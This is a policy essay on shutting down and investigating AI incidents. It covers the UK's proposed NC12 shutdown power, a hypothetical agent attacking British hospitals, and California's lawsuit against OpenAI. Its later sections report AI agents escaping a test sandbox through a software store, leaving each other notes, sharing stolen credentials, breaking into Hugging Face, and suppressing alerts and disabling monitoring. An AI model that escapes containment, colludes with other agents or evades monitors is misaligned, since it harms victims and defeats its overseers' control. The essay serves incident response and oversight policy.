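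The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so a law signed in early 2027 would not be fully in effect until the second half of 2028. Any of the three proposals would still need President Trump's signature.

The power to block a model is different from the power to contain an incident. A regulator blocks a release once, after an evaluation and probably a dispute with the company's lawyers. To contain an incident, it may have to close a customer's account at 4 a.m. and reopen it at noon if the customer turns out to be innocent. A regulator built for evaluations would need separate night staff to do this.

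### An American agent in British hospitals

Suppose a small company in Ohio rents machines in a Virginia data centre and uses them to run an AI agent built on an American developer's hosted model. Nobody has told the agent to attack anything, but at 2 a.m. British time it begins breaking into hospital networks in England. By 6 a.m., 15 hospitals have lost access to their patient records and are sending ambulances elsewhere. The hospitals know little beyond the internet addresses the traffic comes from.

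The hospitals can disconnect their networks at once. If one hesitates, the health secretary can use emergency powers to direct National Health Service bodies. British internet providers can block the Virginia addresses, and would probably do so if the National Cyber Security Centre asked. If they refused, ministers could compel them with emergency regulations. But the agent may change addresses, so blocking them gives responders time but doesn't end the incident.

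The agent's machines are the obvious target, but British ministers have no power over them. Ministers can ask the cloud provider to disconnect the customer, the developer to close the account, and the US government to press both companies. These requests have a good chance of working, because the cloud provider's terms almost certainly forbid attacks on hospitals and no company wants to be responsible for leaving the agent running. The agent could be off by 7:00 if the provider's night staff answer at 6:20 and check the addresses, but it could still be running at lunchtime if the message goes to a general inbox, as OpenAI's notice about the Australian Medicare portal did.

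NC12 would change little. Its trigger is probably met, since a widely available AI system has contributed to large-scale disruption of an essential service. However, the British government could not enforce a shutdown order in Virginia. Ministers could order British data centres to stop running the same model, but that would not stop the agent. It might also take away software that the 15 hospitals were using with hand-held recorders to write up patients' notes while their records were down.

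Suppose the agent has also started a copy on rented machines in Slough, west of London. The last row of the table shows where NC12 would help.

| Action | Present law | With NC12 in force |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the hospitals | Yes | No change |
| Make British internet providers block the agent | Yes, by emergency regulations | No change |
| Close the customer's account with the American developer | Request only | Request only |
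| Turn off the machines in Virginia | Request only | No practical way to enforce an order |
| Turn off the copy in Slough | Probably, by emergency regulations that someone first has to draft | Yes, through a secure line and a procedure that staff have practised |

For the copy in Slough, the main gain is a few hours, which could matter a great deal if the copy was about to reach another 20 hospitals. But neither law provides the most valuable measure in this case, which is a contact at the American cloud provider who will take a British official's call seriously.

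### Whether a national switch is worth having

The Cabinet Office based its refusal on this jurisdictional problem. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that turning off access to a model in an emergency would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

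This is a good argument that a British switch could not prevent a global catastrophe, but it is weaker against using one in ordinary emergencies. On March 12, 2019, Britain's aviation regulator banned the Boeing 737 MAX from UK airspace after two crashes, a day before American regulators grounded it. The ban didn't stop flights elsewhere, but it protected people in Britain while investigators looked for the cause. A power to remove a faulty model from British hospitals could protect patients in the same way. The comparison fails when the harm arrives over the internet from abroad, because cutting off a model's customers in Britain doesn't stop an AI agent running abroad from reaching British systems.

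Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a related objection, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A hospital that depends on one American model would have to make a hard choice about whether to keep using it if it became dangerous, and would lose it anyway if its developer or the US government withdrew it. The Commons rejected a proposal for a national strategy on this dependence by 255 votes to 77 on the day it debated NC12. Ministers could shut down a domestic supplier's model, but a domestic supplier could also have an incident. Hospitals would be better protected if they could change suppliers, or work for a day without any.

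### Harm from the shutdown

A data centre may serve thousands of organisations that have nothing to do with an incident. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 public systems offline, and some stayed down for weeks. An emergency order that shut down a whole site to stop one customer could have similar effects. In the Slough case, the building might also hold the backups that the hospitals need to recover.

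Isolating one customer avoids most of this disruption, so a law should require officials to choose the least disruptive measure that is likely to work. NC12 doesn't include this requirement, although a court would lean towards requiring it under the Human Rights Act and ordinary public law. The order also needs an end date. Under NC12, the data centre has to complete a review before it resumes work. That is sensible for the faulty AI system, but it also keeps unrelated customers offline, such as a bakery whose website is hosted there.

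Gruetzemacher adds that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that the resulting harm will be manageable. Spare power supplies, paper procedures in hospitals and stocks of medicine therefore help with containment as well as recovery. The paper advises that a damaged circuit-breaker should default to disconnection. This is safe for a test laboratory, but the advice needs an exception for systems such as those that control oxygen supply, where the safe default may be to keep the last settings and call a nurse.

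### Switches that nobody has tested

A shutdown order passes through several hands. It has to reach the duty officer, who has to confirm that it is genuine, find the right machines, turn them off and check for copies. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole order works with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If practice raises each step's reliability to 99%, the chance that all five work becomes 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. Real failures are rarely independent, since a network outage could block several steps at once, but the calculation shows why a switch can be unreliable even when each part looks reliable.

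NC12's compulsory exercises directly address this objection. They should test shutdowns under difficult conditions, such as at night, with a key employee on holiday, and with the data centre's normal communications down. The secure line also needs testing because anyone who could forge a minister's order could use it to turn off British data centres, which would make the switch itself a target.

Companies can run many of these tests without a new law. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and train regularly on when to escalate. A government could require such tests in its contracts with AI companies.

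### Vague triggers and overreach

NC12 would apply when an AI system had "contributed to" a compromise. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. Suppose the criminals had used a popular chatbot to improve the wording of an email. The chatbot would have contributed to large-scale disruption of an essential service, and a minister could have argued for turning it off across the country. Turning it off would not have helped the hospitals, because the criminals would already have used the email.

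A precise trigger risks being too narrow, as California found when the attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold. It seems better to keep the trigger fairly broad but require the minister, before giving an order, to believe on reasonable grounds that it would reduce the harm and that a narrower order would not be enough. An order to isolate the machines in Slough would meet this requirement, but the chatbot order would not.

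Smith objects that the government's October amendment overreaches. A developer based anywhere, including the US, could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. More powers could lengthen the delays, and Britain needs the newest models for its own cyber defence. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage, leaving October 26 as probably the only real chance for either House to examine it.

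The complaint about scrutiny is fair, since powers of this kind deserve more than a day of it. The risk of delay depends on how ministers use the powers. The bill doesn't automatically make every developer a critical supplier, and developers should worry much less about a power that ministers can use only in an emergency than about a permanent duty to submit each model for inspection. A company deciding whether to release a model in Britain would want the bill to make that difference clear.

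Parliament could also copy the best safeguard in the older Civil Contingencies Act, under which emergency regulations end after a week unless both Houses vote to keep them. NC12 would have given MPs and peers only a report and a debate, so a shutdown could have continued even if they all opposed it.

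## Investigating an incident and acting on the findings

Once responders have stopped an agent, someone has to find out why it acted that way and check that the cause is gone. In 2026, the company whose agent had misbehaved usually did this itself. California tried to investigate OpenAI, and in November it sued the company, partly because OpenAI had handed over so little.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

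The table lists the main questions, with the attack on Hugging Face as the example.

| Question | Records that answer it | Answer at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version acted? | Version numbers in test logs, a saved copy of the model, its training history | Two models, one of them unreleased |
| What were its instructions? | The task, the scoring rules, messages from other agents | Find and exploit software flaws; some tasks were impossible |
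| What could it reach? | Network rules, tool permissions, a list of the credentials issued | Supposedly no internet, but an internal store of software packages |
| Which safeguard failed? | Alerts, staff messages, records of changes to the system | Among others, staff traced a June alert to the test and let it continue |
| What did it do outside? | The victim's logs | It ran code on 41 servers |

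Training history can matter as much as the logs of the attack. OpenAI traces the first signs of trouble to May 8, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open. It tried to get out through the software store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Within a week, other agents were using the store to leave each other notes. The unreleased model was trained while both these notes and a route to the internet were available, so it may have learned to look for them. METR's investigators couldn't examine anything before June 26, seven weeks after the first file was left.

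An agent's written reasoning is good evidence of its motive but not proof. Ortega notes that, as of 2025, no tool could reliably explain a model's output from its internal workings. An investigator can instead run a saved copy of the model in a sealed replica of the test with one change, such as possible tasks in place of the impossible ones. If the model stops trying to break out, the impossible tasks were probably part of the cause. This only works if the developer has kept the model.

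Few laws specify how long a developer must keep such records. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems, but those rules apply to almost no one yet. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. California's SB 53 requires large developers to keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but does not mention test logs. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve.

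Six months would be too short a time to keep logs, because a developer could have deleted a log from May 8 on November 8, eight days before California sued. A year seems a sensible minimum for routine test logs, given how late companies found some of the 2026 incidents. Once anyone suspects an incident, the developer should keep everything, including the model, until the investigation and any lawsuit are over. Text logs are cheap to store. If one test run takes up 10 megabytes, the 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

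Aviation investigators have also lost evidence to overwritten recordings. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the accident. Congress later required recorders that hold 25 hours.

### Why an agent is hard to trace to its operator

Hugging Face could see an intruder in its servers but could not tell who was responsible. The agents had logged in with credentials that real users had accidentally exposed online, so part of the activity appeared to come from those users. The agents also sent some requests through public web services, which would hide their origin.

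Even OpenAI couldn't easily tell which agent had taken each action. Many of its research tasks shared a credential for the software store by design, so the credential alone didn't identify the agent using it. On July 10, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board, where agents in other tests could pick them up. The break-in therefore involved many test runs, and an investigator who studied only the last one would have seen an agent use a credential without seeing where it came from.

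Investigators may also find the agent without learning who is responsible. A developer, a customer and a cloud provider can each hold part of the record, and the customer may have given the agent its instructions under a false name.

GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of agents. One method is to attach a cryptographic signature to each request an agent sends, so that a website can check who operates the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does this. Signatures on Claude's visa applications would have helped the State Department. They would probably have been missing at Hugging Face, because the agents got out by a route that OpenAI didn't know was open.

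For breakouts, requiring developers to answer a victim's query quickly would be more useful. The victim would send the time of the intrusion and the internet addresses involved, and each developer would check them against its records of outgoing traffic. Developers would therefore need to record all traffic leaving their networks, including traffic from machines that aren't supposed to have a connection.

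### Four kinds of investigator

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | None | The company decides what to publish |
| An outside firm it hires or invites | Whatever the company allows | Limited, since the company chooses the firm and the scope | Can be good, if the firm is free to publish |
| A regulator or prosecutor | Can demand records, but the company may resist | Strong | Witnesses have reason to say little |
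| An independent safety board | Can demand records, if the law allows it | Strong | Probably the best, if the law keeps its conclusions out of court |

In its own report, OpenAI describes in detail how the agents moved from one system to another and concedes several missed warnings. But in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the report quotes essentially none of the models' or employees' reasoning. Readers therefore can't judge why the staff who saw the June alert thought it was safe to continue.

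METR and Redwood Research were more forthcoming about the agents' reasoning, but their access was poor. According to Jackson and Ford, their three researchers had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. Working eight hours a day, they would have had less than nine minutes per transcript, even if they ignored the message board. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to do the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI did not let them use the unreleased model, which ran 95% of the agents. They received a much more complete set of data only on their last visit, and it greatly changed their view of what the agents had been trying to do.

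OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them at all. An investigator with legal powers could have stayed longer, started with the full data and used another company's model to check Sol's reading.

Regulators and prosecutors have such powers, and several were using them by autumn. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. Their lawyers may lack technical knowledge, though. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. The company had not released it, and some legal duties depend on whether a model has been released.

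The usual model for an independent board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It can subpoena records, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It lets engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help investigate because they know the aircraft, but it keeps their lawyers out. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence, though they can use the underlying facts.

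No such board exists for AI. The closest American attempt was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed all the board's members in January 2025. An AI board would need its powers and its members' terms written into law.

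Ortega proposes letting one agency investigate the cause of an incident and then order every relevant developer to adopt the resulting fixes. Investigators would get documents, extensive use of the model and some access to its inner workings. In aviation the NTSB only recommends changes, and a separate regulator, the FAA, decides whether to require them. A single agency would be faster, which matters when developers replace their models every few months. But employees would know that whatever they told the investigators could lead directly to orders against their company.

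### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

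The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It calls the agents' attack on websites "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for.

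The dispute over subpoenas concerns those other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and instead sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

The suit rests on two general laws that weren't written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It has no equivalent of SB 53's thresholds for deaths or property damage, so California can sue over an attack that OpenAI didn't have to report to the state. The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Bonta argues that unsafe tests threaten anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, holding companies that had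 made lead paint responsible for cleaning it up in homes. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A court might still hesitate to accept a nuisance claim over an attack whose known damage was limited.

Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI works and requiring the company to give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

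The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against both companies, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted misleading communications one by one. In a case about surgical mesh, this led to penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could therefore be worth far more than the claim about its tests.

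OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Other developers' incidents support his first point, but they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. His statement doesn't address the figure of 80.

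| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Established: OpenAI accepts it |
| OpenAI's staff saw warning signs beforehand | Established by OpenAI's own report; whether they acted unreasonably is for the court |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Alleged; Bonta attributes the figure to OpenAI |
| OpenAI learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it | Contradicted by OpenAI's report, which credits an internal alert on July 19 |
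| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Alleged; OpenAI says it has cooperated |

At a press conference, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That could suggest 80 similar attacks, but "lost control" might also include an agent that got round a restriction for a few minutes and affected nobody. Without a list, nobody outside OpenAI and perhaps Bonta's office can tell how many incidents were serious.

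On November 22, Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which The News International published the next day, mentioned no ruling. The allegations remain untested in court.

### How assigning blame can conflict with learning

The suit shows why a company might regret being open, since its most striking number came from OpenAI. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers badly need to know both, but a lawyer at another company who reads the complaint will probably advise publishing less.

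OpenAI's alleged response to the subpoena fits the same pattern. A full account of 80 incidents would be extremely useful for preventing further ones, but it would also give the state a list of possible violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $2,500 per defendant. A cautious company would hand over as little as the law allows, even if its engineers wanted to share everything.

Bonta would answer that OpenAI wasn't sharing enough anyway. He argues in the complaint that people need to analyze the incidents to prevent them, and that OpenAI is obstructing this. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal emails and make its employees testify under oath, which METR could not do. Lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of internal documents public, and researchers still use them. However, a court can keep trade secrets sealed, and OpenAI could settle before most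 of the evidence becomes public.

The two purposes also lead to different questions. To prove foreseeability, Bonta's lawyers need to show which employees knew about the message board and when. An engineer at another company would learn more from knowing why an alert that looked routine was important than from knowing who dismissed it. The NTSB faced this conflict after the Alaska Airlines accident. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that focusing on the names of individual Boeing workers could discourage them from talking to investigators.

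A safety board could reduce the conflict if the law protected its interviews and conclusions but not the underlying facts. Employees could explain the June alert to the board, while prosecutors could still obtain the alert itself and OpenAI's logs and emails. If the protection also covered the facts, a company could give its most damaging documents to the board and then refuse to give them to anyone else.

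GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigative board could not examine everything: Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, counts more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets have recorded since 2014. The board would do better to choose events that reveal a new kind of failure than those with the most victims. Under that rule, it would have investigated the message board in May, before any outside company was hurt, if anyone had reported it.

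### Corrective plans and follow-up

GovAI wants developers to be required to plan how they will fix a failure, and wants someone to check that they do. OpenAI's experience in July strongly supports such a check. After agents took over the software store, OpenAI disabled the credential they had misused and blocked the route they had taken. Within days, agents were exploiting a different flaw in the same store. OpenAI had fixed the first flaw, but its agents could still use the store to communicate and to reach the internet.

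A follow-up should therefore test whether the dangerous behaviour is still possible. In OpenAI's case, outside testers could give a capable agent an impossible task in a copy of the new environment and see whether the agent gets out. They could also trigger a severe alert at 3 a.m. and time how long staff take to stop the test.

Plans have to be specific enough to test. When Attorney General Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he said he had secured concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). An inspector can't check a goal that general. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes more concrete promises that OpenAI made after the attack, such as less internet access and tighter control of its models' weights. Each promise still needs a deadline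 and a named person responsible for it.

California could obtain such a plan through its lawsuit. A judge could order OpenAI to meet specific standards and appoint a monitor to report on its progress. The order would bind OpenAI much more firmly than its own promises, but it would not apply to other companies and might take years to obtain.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses a lighter method, publishing each recommendation with a status such as "open, unacceptable response". The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days. A regulator can still refuse a recommendation, but must do so publicly. An AI board could publish similar statuses for each developer within weeks.

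### Sharing the lessons

A fix at one company doesn't protect the others. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, or require an independent investigation. OpenAI voluntarily presented its findings at a security conference in August and published a long report.

The developers' agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum is too narrow to fill this gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers risks to national security and public safety, such as help with weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Claude's false murder tip would probably not be covered, although any company that lets agents browse the web could learn from the case.

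Trade secrets are an obstacle to investigations. To explain why a model behaved as it did, an investigator may need to see its weights, training data and reward system, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. Investigators can examine these on the company's premises, as METR's investigators did with OpenAI's transcripts, and leave with only their notes. For instance, they can then report that a model was trained to be unusually persistent, without explaining how. Developers should not be able to use trade secrecy to conceal that a safeguard failed.

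Published details can also help attackers. When OpenAI discovered the first takeover of the software store, it privately told the store's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day and published a report seven weeks later. Other companies that used the same software needed the warning sooner, but an early public description would have shown criminals how to break in. A sensible order is to tell the maker first, then other developers who may be exposed, and the public once a fix is available.

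The most useful lessons often need no dangerous detail. Any developer can act on knowing that agents shared a password, left each other messages in an internal store and escaped through it, without seeing the commands the agents typed. Another reason to leave out the commands is that developers train new models on text from the internet, so a future agent could learn the technique from the report.

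Thorough investigations would also cost money. If a person needs an hour to read each of 1,000 transcripts, three investigators working 40 hours a week would need more than eight weeks just to read them. That is still a small expense for a frontier developer, and a government could fund a board through a levy on the largest developers. Making investigations fast is harder than funding them. NTSB investigations often take more than a year, by which time an AI developer may have retired the model. The NTSB reduces the effect of this delay by publishing preliminary facts within about 30 days and issuing urgent recommendations before it has determined the cause. An AI board that did the same in July could have told every developer by mid-August to check its shared credentials.
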